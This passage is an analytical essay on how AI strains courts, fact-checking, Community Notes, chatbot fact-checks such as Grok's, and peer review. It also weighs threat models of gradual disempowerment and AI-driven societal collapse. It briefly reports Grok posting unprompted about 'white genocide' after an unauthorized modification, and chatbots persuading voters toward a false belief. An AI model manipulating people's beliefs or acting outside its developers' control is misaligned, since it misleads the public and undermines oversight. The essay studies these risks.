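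In many lawsuits, no one contests the plaintiff's evidence. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff, often after little more than a check of the paperwork. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70% of American debt collection suits had ended this way over the previous decade. A debt collector could support hundreds of claims with AI-generated invoices without facing anyone in court who knew they were false. No such case seems to be on record, but even if the practice were common, few cases would be recorded because the invoices would go unchallenged.

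In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the husband obtained the divorce after giving notice by newspaper advertisement. The wife later asked the trial court to reopen the case because she hadn't been properly notified. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. On the wife's appeal, the appeals court threw out the order. It also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 because the lawyer's appeal brief contained more invented cases. A person who couldn't afford an appeal would have been stuck with the order.

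Emergency orders are also vulnerable, because a judge may have to act within hours after hearing only one side. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes a Florida woman who spent two days in jail for violating a protective order after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate texts from her. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. People could forge text messages long before AI, but a cloned voice making threats would be harder to dismiss. Erica Yew, a California judge, has said she would struggle to detect one submitted in support of a protective order.

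Courts could use software to do some of the checking that a missing opponent would have done. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records, and Charlotin has also built a reference checker. A clerk could run every citation in an undefended case through one of these tools before the judge signs anything. That would catch most invented decisions but not a forged invoice, because no database lists the invoices a company really sent.

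## Fact-checking by professionals, crowds and AI

False posts on social media, like undefended lawsuits, often have no opponent with a reason to check them. In 2016, Facebook's owner, now called Meta, began paying outside fact-checkers to check some posts. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people.

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme, starting with the United States. Tweakers' *Meta gaat stoppen met factchecken en stapt over naar communitynotes* quotes him as saying that the checkers had been too biased in choosing what to check and that the programme had too often become a tool of censorship. Fact-checkers reject both charges. The American programme closed that April, and Meta replaced it with a version of Community Notes, a system from X (formerly Twitter) in which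 volunteers write corrections and rate each other's work.

### Less money for professionals

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta supplied an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. Total revenue fell at 45% of the organisations, and 38% cut full-time staff, up from 15% the year before. The share that checked claims about public health fell from 96% to 86%, and the share for climate science fell from 75% to 56%.

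Meta was one cause, and another was the American government's closure of USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had funded media in many countries. Fact-checking hasn't collapsed, though. PolitiFact reports that the Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted 437 active projects in mid-2026, only 27 below the 2024 peak. But more than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025 while only 10 started, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters’ Lab 2026 census* (2026).

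Much of fact-checkers' remaining income depends on Meta. According to XYZ's *Zuckerberg zmienia zdanie w kwestii cenzury?*, the company said early in 2026 that it had no concrete plans to end its fact-checking programme in Europe. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September and suggested that its work with fact-checkers there could end.

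Community notes and professional fact-checks cover different claims. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, the figure was 20.5%. Meta replied that its notes now label twice as many American posts a day as its old fact-checking programme did. Both can be true if volunteers mostly correct claims that AFP does not check.

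### How X decides which notes to show

X doesn't simply count votes. Its software models each rating of a note as

r = m + a_u + b_n + f_u · f_n.

Here r is 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The general mean m is the same for everyone, and a_u is the rater's leniency. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, so it raises the rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms is b_n. The software picks the values that best reproduce all the past ratings. It gets no data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds run roughly from left (negative) to right (positive).

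Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, with a viewpoint of +1, rate two notes. The general mean is 0.4, and a_u is zero because all the raters are equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 80% | 100% |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90% | 20% |
| Helpful ratings out of 100 | 82 | 84 |
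| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Note's helpfulness (b_n) | 0.45 | 0.20 |

For Note B, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the right, which matches the ratings. X's published rules have put the basic threshold for b_n at about 0.40, so X would show Note A and not Note B, although more raters found B helpful. Another thousand helpful ratings from the left wouldn't help Note B.

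The real software also pulls b_n towards zero, so b_n stays near zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

This makes it hard for one camp to take over the system, but the formula measures agreement rather than truth. If Note B accurately corrects a rumour that the right wants to believe, ordinary users will never see it, though they would see a mistaken note that pleased both camps.

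### Good notes that come late or never

Community Notes seem to work fairly well once they are shown. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes, so they have an interest in the answer, but most of the research they cite is by outsiders. One group found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. A third judged 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Experiments with professional fact-checkers' labels are a rough guide to how notes affect belief. Cameron Martel and David Rand, studying more than 14,000 Americans, found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by almost 28%.

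Few posts get a note in time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to verify. Volunteers or AI writers had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% had a note displayed. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post.

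If a typical note arrives when a post has already had half of its reposts, and then cuts the rest by 46%, the notes prevent

0.07 × 0.5 × 0.46 ≈ 0.016,

or under 2% of all reposts of these false posts. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because popular posts get notes more often.

Most notes never receive a verdict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, found that between September 2025 and March 2026 X showed 8.9% of the notes people wrote, while 79.5% were still waiting for more ratings. Some of the waiting notes had too few raters, and a filter was holding back others because their support came mainly from one side.

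X also never shows a note confirming that a post is true, though volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes for the posts that Wack and Warren studied. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish such verdicts either. In a database of 39 organisations, about 8% of verdicts were "true". Of the doubted posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% true. By that measure, the people asking were about as likely to be doubting something true as something false, but X's notes and professional fact-checking are designed almost entirely to deal with false claims.

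### AI joins the volunteers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. According to Miller and colleagues, anyone can build one, but it must pass three tests on its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must pass a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without giving an opinion. None of these tests checks whether a note is true, so the raters have to judge that.

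The number of notes an admitted writer may submit each day depends on its record. X calculates a score by subtracting the number of notes that raters rejected from the number they found helpful, then dividing by the writer's total. A writer with 15 helpful notes and 5 rejected ones out of 100 scores 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. A writer that scores 20% may submit 500.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer that submitted 1,614 fact-checking notes to X over three months, and compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right, and there was no clear one on posts about AI-generated content. X still showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker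 attribute this largely to timing, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

The R Street Institute looked at all notes on X and found that the platform showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. AI notes took a median of six hours to get a verdict, about as long as human notes. When raters disliked an AI note, their most common complaint was that it wasn't needed. One AI writer identified a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke.

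All these comparisons measure what raters approve of. A model that learns from past ratings will get better at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced, and raters may not open the sources. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI bot that wrote an incorrect note about a video of a "No Kings" protest against President Trump and later corrected it.

AI writers took over much of the work within a year. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. By June, X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of shown notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, the number of shown notes written by people fell by at least a tenth, and most of the AI notes added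 to the total rather than replacing human notes. The Community Writer's notes also used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. This low share matters because ratings depend on volunteers' limited attention, which AI writers don't increase.

### "@grok is this true?"

Many users ask a chatbot instead of the volunteers. Wack and Warren report that Grok's median response time is 59 seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than 1.5 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

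One study compared Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a professional 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the gap almost vanished, with 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the professionals. Since the professionals disagreed with one another about how to rate a post about as often as Grok disagreed with them, Grok's disagreement rate of roughly 40% is not an error rate. A single verdict from either Grok or a professional is less authoritative than it looks. Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated.

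Chatbots' fact-checks seem to have become more helpful to readers as the models improved. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that an early ChatGPT model identified most false headlines but didn't make readers better at telling true from false. It lowered belief in true headlines it mislabelled as false, and raised belief in false headlines when it gave an uncertain verdict. In the newer experiment by Renault and colleagues, with 1,592 Americans, chatbot verdicts improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. However, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok.

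Breaking news is harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about footage from the fighting. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war Grok missed some manipulated material but answered correctly in other cases, sometimes citing Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. In the first hours of a war, there may be no reliable report for a chatbot to find. An answer within a minute could in principle stop an official from acting on a fake, but answers are least dependable in those early hours.

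### More correction or more shared mistakes

In the earlier model of false belief, 18% of believers give up a falsehood each month and 10% of the population believe it. If chatbots persuaded another 5% of believers to give it up each month, the share who believe it would settle at 8%. The conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs make this hopeful case plausible. But chatbots also answer people who doubt something true, and they can confirm that doubt as easily as refute it.

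If cheap checking also led platforms and donors to stop paying professionals, and the other sources of correction lost half their effect, chatbots would raise the total correction rate only to 14%. False belief would then settle at 12.5%, or at 18% for falsehoods that the chatbots themselves repeat. These numbers are illustrative. The chatbots' average accuracy would not reveal the falsehoods they repeat, because they could be right about nearly everything else.

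X is already partly exposed to shared errors like this. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok to draft its notes and a third to help screen them, so related models now answer users' questions and write half of the visible corrections. A fault can also reach everyone at once. In 2025 Grok began posting unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, and its developer blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

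Human raters still decide which of the Community Writer's notes the public sees, and X lets other developers compete with it. Notes also contradicted Grok fairly often in early 2026, when people wrote most of them. Wack and Warren's figures imply that, among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, about a fifth of the displayed notes were on posts it had called true, though over a third of those notes only added context. If that share falls as AI writes more of the notes, Grok and the notes may both have become more accurate, or they may now make the same mistakes. Only a comparison with the findings of people who had checked the posts independently could show which.

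Journalists and professional fact-checkers also supply much of the evidence that AI fact-checking uses. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models did poorly alone and better when researchers gave them selected evidence. The R Street Institute found that AI notes often cite news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, Snopes and AFP. Yet only 2.9% of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025.

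## Which kind of damage could become a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means either mass death, on the scale of the 1918 flu pandemic that killed 50 to 100 million people, or a lasting loss of a society's ability to recover from its mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. Most of the cases so far involve some harm, but few people would call a shortage of fact-checkers or an invented eyelid disease a catastrophe.

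| Case | Target | Speed | Can people reverse it? | Evidence for AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups with a shared adviser | Institution | Years | Yes, if some members keep exploring | Models only |
| An invented disease | Belief content | Weeks | Yes, once someone checks | One well-documented hoax |
| Persuasion by chatbots | Belief content | Minutes | Political opinions mostly drift back | Large randomised experiments |
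| False posts and chatbot answers | Belief content | Days to months | Usually | Good counts, little on belief |
| Fabricated events in a crisis | Belief content, in a few heads | Minutes to days | Not after a missile launch | Seven episodes, no disaster |
| Generalized distrust | Belief content, including trust | Years | Unknown | Experiments, but no clear trend due to AI |
| AI search answers and reporting | Institution | Years | Slowly, by rehiring reporters | Strong for lost visits, weak for lost reporting |
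| Peer review | Institution | Months to years | Partly, through retractions | Strong for invented references, none for missed errors overall |
| Courts | Institution | Weeks to months | Yes, for people who can appeal | About 2,200 known cases, total unknown |
| Fact-checking | Institution | About a year | Partly | Good on volume and speed, weaker on accuracy |

Only the crisis case, which involves content damage, could lead to something irreversible within an hour. The case for worrying more about institutions therefore has to rest on how far the damage spreads and how long it lasts, rather than on how fast it happens.

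### The scaling argument

The argument for institutions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and institutions will always make some errors.
2. An error rarely becomes a catastrophe if somebody corrects it in time.
3. A false belief affects one question, whereas a loss of correction affects every question the institution handles.
4. The loss also hides itself, because the institution that would normally report errors is the one that has stopped finding them.
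5. Institutional damage can therefore grow into a larger harm than content damage can.

Suppose 1,000 important errors enter a society's journals, courts and newspapers each year, and each takes two years to correct. At any time, about 2,000 errors are uncorrected. A propaganda campaign that adds ten falsehoods a year raises the total to 2,020. If the correction time doubles instead, the total rises to 4,000.

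The first premise is hard to dispute. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found at most a third of the major errors researchers had planted, and mathematics is the only field where software can check an argument completely.

The second holds for slow disasters. Suppose a new virus infects half of the world's eight billion people over two years and kills 1% of those infected, or 40 million people. Because of a fraudulent trial, health agencies buy a useless vaccine instead of one that would have prevented 80% of the deaths. If a journal retracts the trial after 13 days, as *The Lancet* did with the Surgisphere study, and the agencies switch at once, the error causes about 570,000 deaths. If nobody exposes the fraud before the pandemic ends, the error causes 32 million. These figures assume both vaccines are available from the start and deaths are spread evenly over the two years.

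That would be a catastrophe, and careless reviewers would share the blame, but they could not have caused it without the virus. Two years is also a long time for the error to go uncorrected, because doctors would see vaccinated patients dying. For it to last that long, several institutions would have to fail at once.

The second premise fails when a decision is made quickly and can't be reversed, such as launching a missile in response to a warning. In that case, a correction comes too late unless somebody checks the warning first.

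The third premise is true of the number of errors but not necessarily of the danger, because errors on some questions are far more dangerous than on others. Suppose each of the 2,000 uncorrected errors has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of about 0.2% a year, and doubling the correction time adds another 0.2 percentage points. A single false belief with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe that year would add as much. The argument for institutions is therefore weaker the more the danger is concentrated in a few questions, such as whether an enemy has launched its missiles, rather than spread over thousands. The danger seems more likely to be spread over many questions if the catastrophe is a slow decline, and concentrated in a few if it is sudden mass death.

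The fourth premise is only partly true. No court keeps a list of the false citations it failed to catch, but outsiders with the right software found thousands of invented references that reviewers had missed. False beliefs can also go unnoticed, for example when people pick them up in private conversations with a chatbot.

### Slow collapse and lost influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how gradual damage could end in collapse. On its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it is destroyed by a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined damage can be irreversible. Most writing on existential risk from AI focuses instead on a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources.

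Her example is set in 2040. Synthetic documents and recordings have undermined the usual ways of verifying a claim, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is real. Surveillance, unemployment and hacking have also worsened. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust caused by the earlier disinformation hinders attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

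In this story, something else causes the blackout, and the damage to shared knowledge stops people from recovering. That makes the damage relevant to the second half of the definition of catastrophe. But the story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. The pandemic did disrupt almost every country, but scientists developed vaccines within a year and most economies recovered, so it only partly supports her reply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI disinformation among the risks that people could eventually recover from, and calls a collapse with no recovery extremely improbable.

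Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is this complicated and calls for monitoring and simulations to find the thresholds. That is a reasonable research plan, but until someone carries it out, the hypothesis makes few testable predictions.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their economies, states and cultures without any collapse. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they have always needed human work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and that reason weakens if the state lives on taxes from AI companies instead. In a milder version, people grow richer while their influence shrinks,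 so the usual economic statistics would look healthy.

The argument about culture comes closest to being about false belief. The need for living believers used to limit ruinous ideologies, because communities that adopted them tended to fail. AI systems that create and spread ideas would weaken that limit. They could also produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam that people slowly learned. Suppose a society needs ten years to get used to each new kind of deception. If a new kind arrives every twenty years, the society faces an unfamiliar one half of the time, but if one arrives every year, it faces about ten at once.

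Kulveit and colleagues leave research and law aside, but they think similar arguments would apply. Journals need reviewers and newspapers need readers, who can complain or leave. If AI systems wrote, reviewed and read most papers, few people would be able to notice a problem or object to it. This is still far from the present, when journals depend on human reviewers and don't have enough of them.

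Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. Jedlička thinks the worst disruptions may come from conflict over AI that people believe is imminent, perhaps before it arrives.

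This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies that gain from replacing people will use the money to influence politics and public opinion, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Still, the cases here support Jedlička on one point, because opposition appeared in nearly all of them. Conferences trapped reviewers who used forbidden AI, judges fined lawyers, and British publishers won the right to opt out of Google's AI features. But the publishers won two years after Google launched its AI summaries in America, so opposition isn't always quick.

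### A "death sentence" and its critics

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) claim more bluntly that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, rather than the courts and hospitals that put them into practice. They argue that AI harms these norms even when everyone uses it as its designers intended.

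Their first charge is that AI harms institutions by undermining expertise, whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, people get less practice and pass on less of what they know to their successors, and when it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake. The experiments in which people gave up sooner after AI help lend this some support, but the same argument would apply to a calculator or a brilliant colleague, and institutions have gained from both.

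Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI short-circuits decisions. If an AI filter chooses which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have risen, without a reason that she or the staff could challenge. They add that an AI system won't risk defying its superiors, as Stanislav Petrov did when he didn't report the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as an attack. Petrov is a good example, because a system that automatically passed the alarm to his superiors would have removed the person who doubted it. But his case doesn't show that institutions need human judgment at every step, or that the next officer would judge as well as he did.

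The last charge is that AI isolates people, which leaves institutions with less of the trust and honest disagreement they need to adapt. In a study cited for this claim, 54% of people who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less creative, and 42% as less trustworthy. These harms are real, but they are far less serious than the collapse of an institution.

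In an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that they compare AI with ideal institutions and overlook ways it could help existing ones. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for instance, often has to choose between imperfect AI advice and none.

Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell. He points out that public trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were declining before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant on a house already on fire. He also suggests that the two sides disagree about method. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as wanting precaution against an irreversible loss. Precaution makes sense if the loss is irreversible, but Hartzog and Silbey would need to show that it is.

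The damage may also depend on how the AI is designed. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the paper but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for tools built for a particular institution. If such tools would do much less harm, the phrase "death sentence" is too strong.

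Even if Hartzog and Silbey are right about democracy, they don't explain how damage to it could lead to mass death. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues offer a possible link by arguing that a society with weak institutions will find it harder to coordinate against other dangers, including dangerous AI. They imagine a public consultation in which the agency verifies every commenter's identity. If most people use AI to write their comments, officials can no longer judge from a long, well-argued comment how much its author knows or cares. They could misread what the public wants even though nobody lied. As in the vaccine example, the damage is dangerous mainly because it leaves people less protected against something else.

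### One false belief in the right head

False beliefs can cause a catastrophe in far fewer steps than failing institutions can. One president's false belief about incoming missiles could be enough, even if every journal, court and newspaper were working perfectly.

But a false belief of this kind usually has to get past the military's own checks, which are an epistemic institution. If sound checks let one false alarm through, as they sometimes will, the immediate cause is still a false belief. If AI has made the checks less reliable, the cause is both kinds of damage. The case in which American aircraft set off for a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake suggests that this combination is realistic.

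A false belief held by millions can also lead voters to close an institution that works well. Suppose voters come to believe that an honest health agency hides vaccine deaths. A candidate who promises to abolish the agency trails by 1.5 percentage points. A fifth of voters talk to a chatbot that argues his case, and 5% of those switch to him from his opponent. He gains 1% of all votes and his opponent loses 1%, so he wins by half a point. The 5% is near the top of what the Canadian and Polish experiments suggest for a single chatbot, and well above the American result. The example also leaves out any campaign on the other side.

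Jedlička gives a bank run as an example of a related process, the self-fulfilling prophecy. The health agency would be worse off than the bank in one respect, because voters can close it even if its performance hasn't changed.

There seems to be no recorded case of an AI-induced belief leading to the closure of a public institution. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme only three months after its chief executive's accusation of bias, but an executive made that decision, not misled voters. A later government can also reopen a closed agency, so the loss lasts only if the staff and records have gone, or if voters can no longer remove the people who closed it.

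### Reasons to expect less

A society also has many institutions that can catch the same error. Suppose journals, regulators, courts, newspapers and universities each independently catch half of all serious errors.

| Condition of the five institutions | Errors that escape all of them |
|---|---|
| All work normally | 3% |
| One stops working completely | 6% |
| All five catch 30% instead of 50% | 17% |
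| All catch 50%, but rely on one AI model and miss the same errors | 50% |

In the table, losing one institution does little harm. A moderate decline in all of them does much more, and shared blind spots do the most, even though each institution looks as good as before. This comparison is the best reply to the scaling argument, and it also shows when that argument would succeed. Real institutions fall somewhere between these rows. For example, newspapers rely on journals for medical news, and an appeals court can't correct a case that nobody appeals.

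Institutions also adapt, and AI can help them. Software now checks references that reviewers never looked up, and X has more corrections because AI writes some of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the drop in effort that lets people flood an agency with comments might also make new kinds of institution possible. But every such tool adds to the danger in the last row of the table if everyone buys it from the same company.

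Societies have absorbed earlier shocks, which is some reason for optimism, but the adjustment can be slow and violent. Jotwell gives the example of newspapers, which benefited when computers replaced typewriters and typesetting machines, although strikes by typesetters against the change helped put four newspapers out of business, including the *New York Herald Tribune*. The printing press is a less comforting precedent. It spread manuals for witch-hunters as well as works of science, and the first scientific journals appeared only in 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg. Europe took a long time to absorb that shock and went through terrible religious wars in the process. A similar upheaval could be far more destructive today, because weapons now exist that could destroy a continent within hours.

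Similar safeguards protect against the dangers of false belief. Fixed terms, independent courts and constitutional limits make it harder for one misled electorate to do permanent harm, and some nuclear powers can wait before they retaliate. But these safeguards are themselves institutions, so this reply holds only while they function.

### When each kind of damage causes the other

A sceptic could object that the distinction between false beliefs and failing institutions is useless if each leads to the other. Tracing the effects in both directions helps to test this objection.

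In the first loop, AI persuades readers that an honest newspaper invents its stories. Some cancel their subscriptions, the newspaper lays off reporters, and its remaining staff make more mistakes and correct fewer of them. Readers then believe more falsehoods, and those who distrusted the newspaper can point to real errors.

The other loop begins with reviewers who have too many papers to read, so they approve more flawed ones. Chatbots and other researchers repeat these papers' claims, and a scandal follows. The public decides that science in general can't be trusted, politicians cut its funding, and the remaining reviewers have even less time.

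| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI can make people believe something false about an organisation | Good for conspiracy theories, untested for newspapers |
| People act on such a belief | Customers withdrew money from Metro Bank because of rumours |
| Lost income leads to fewer reporters | Layoffs at some publishers, with several possible causes |
| Fewer reporters means more uncorrected falsehoods | Plausible, but not measured here |
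| More submissions means more flawed papers pass | Invented references passed more often, but nobody has measured reviewers' overall detection rate |
| Chatbots and researchers repeat the flawed claims | Documented for bixonimania |
| News of the errors lowers trust in sound research | Coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true claims, but not specifically in science |
| Lower trust leads to cuts and weaker review | Conjecture |

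Most of the links have some support, but nobody seems to have followed either loop all the way round. That matters because a loop does not always run out of control. If a loss of 100 units of correction causes a further loss of 20 on the next round, then 4, and so on, the total settles at 125. If each round causes 90% of the previous round's loss, the total reaches 1,000. The damage grows until something else stops it only if each round causes at least as much loss as the one before. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would need a loop close to that point, or a large outside shock, and no existing measurements show how close any society is.

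Even a complete loop would leave the two kinds of damage needing different remedies, just as poverty and illness do.

The famine in China between 1959 and 1961 shows how deadly false beliefs and failing institutions can be together, even without AI. Local officials who were afraid to admit poor harvests reported enormous ones, and the state took grain from the villages based on those figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, which gave others a reason to keep quiet. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. Bad farming policy caused much of the shortage, but false reports and the silencing of critics allowed it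 to continue. Sen argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

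## How each kind of damage would be detected

A survey of false beliefs can miss errors that also appear in the source it uses for correct answers. A researcher measuring false beliefs about a vaccine needs an answer key, and will usually take it from medical journals. If the journals have published an invented trial in which a useless vaccine works, and 90% of the public believes the vaccine works, the researcher will conclude that 90% of people are right. China had a more severe version of this problem in 1959, when official harvest figures showed plenty of grain because the officials hiding the shortfall also supplied the numbers.

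So even a survey with honest, attentive respondents can detect content damage only while the institution behind its answer key is sound. Institutional damage needs another method. The obvious one is to count corrections, but

corrections = errors × share of errors caught.

Suppose a journal publishes 200 seriously flawed papers one year and eventually retracts 120 of them, or 60%. If it retracts only 60 of the next year's papers, it may have published half as many seriously flawed papers, or it may have published just as many and its editors caught only 30% of them.

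A *leading indicator* is a measurement that worsens before a failure, while a *lagging indicator* worsens only afterwards. Many of the available indicators are ambiguous, meaning they can move the same way whether checking is getting better or worse.

### Counting and timing retractions

Scientists keep better records of their corrections than most professions do. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined about 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000. The retracted share doubled every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for papers from 2021, so growth in the number of papers doesn't explain the rise. But their data can't show whether research got worse or critics got better at exposing bad research. In the United States the share has recently been flat or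 falling, which Venturini and colleagues think could reflect stronger screening. It could also mean that fewer people are checking American papers.

Retraction rates differ too much between publishers to reflect only the quality of their papers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. A publisher's rate also depends on how willing and able it is to retract papers. At the Association for Computing Machinery, a society that publishes computer science research, 98.3% of the 354 retractions came from a single incident and none were for plagiarism. The association calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", so the lack of retractions for plagiarism is weak evidence that its authors never plagiarise.

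The latest retraction counts are just as hard to interpret. *2025 insights*, from the open Spanish database RetractBASE, lists 1,473 retracted articles for 2025, down 60% from 3,715 for 2024. It suggests that mass retractions inflated the 2024 figure, or that databases haven't caught up with 2025. A single journal can also shift the total. *Heliyon* retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 the year before. Recorded retractions for computer-generated content grew by 210%, but editors have only recently started looking for it.

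Venturini and colleagues found a median time from publication to retraction of about two years for papers from the last decade. Oppenlaender found medians ranging from weeks to years at different publishers. If a publisher retracts a hundred fraudulent papers from ten years ago, its median goes up even though its error correction has improved. Correction also always looks faster for recent years, because any 2025 paper that a journal has already retracted was retracted soon after publication.

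It helps to measure how long journals take to act on an error after readers notice it. On PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, 20,784 papers received comments before they were retracted. The median gap between the first comment and the retraction was ten months, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. A longer gap would suggest that journals had become slower to act even though critics were as alert as ever. This measure leaves out papers that readers criticised but no journal retracted.

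Correction time also extends past a paper's retraction. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* mentions a 2026 analysis of 151 papers that had been retracted or had received another editorial notice. The notices didn't change how often other researchers cited the papers.

### Counting the people who check

Editors can count refusals to review before they find out how many errors got through, so refusals are a leading indicator of failing peer review. Publons, a service that recorded reviewers' work, reported in 2018 that editors had sent an average of 1.9 invitations for each completed review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017. It also reported that the median review took five hours. Nobody seems to publish regular updates of either figure across all of science.

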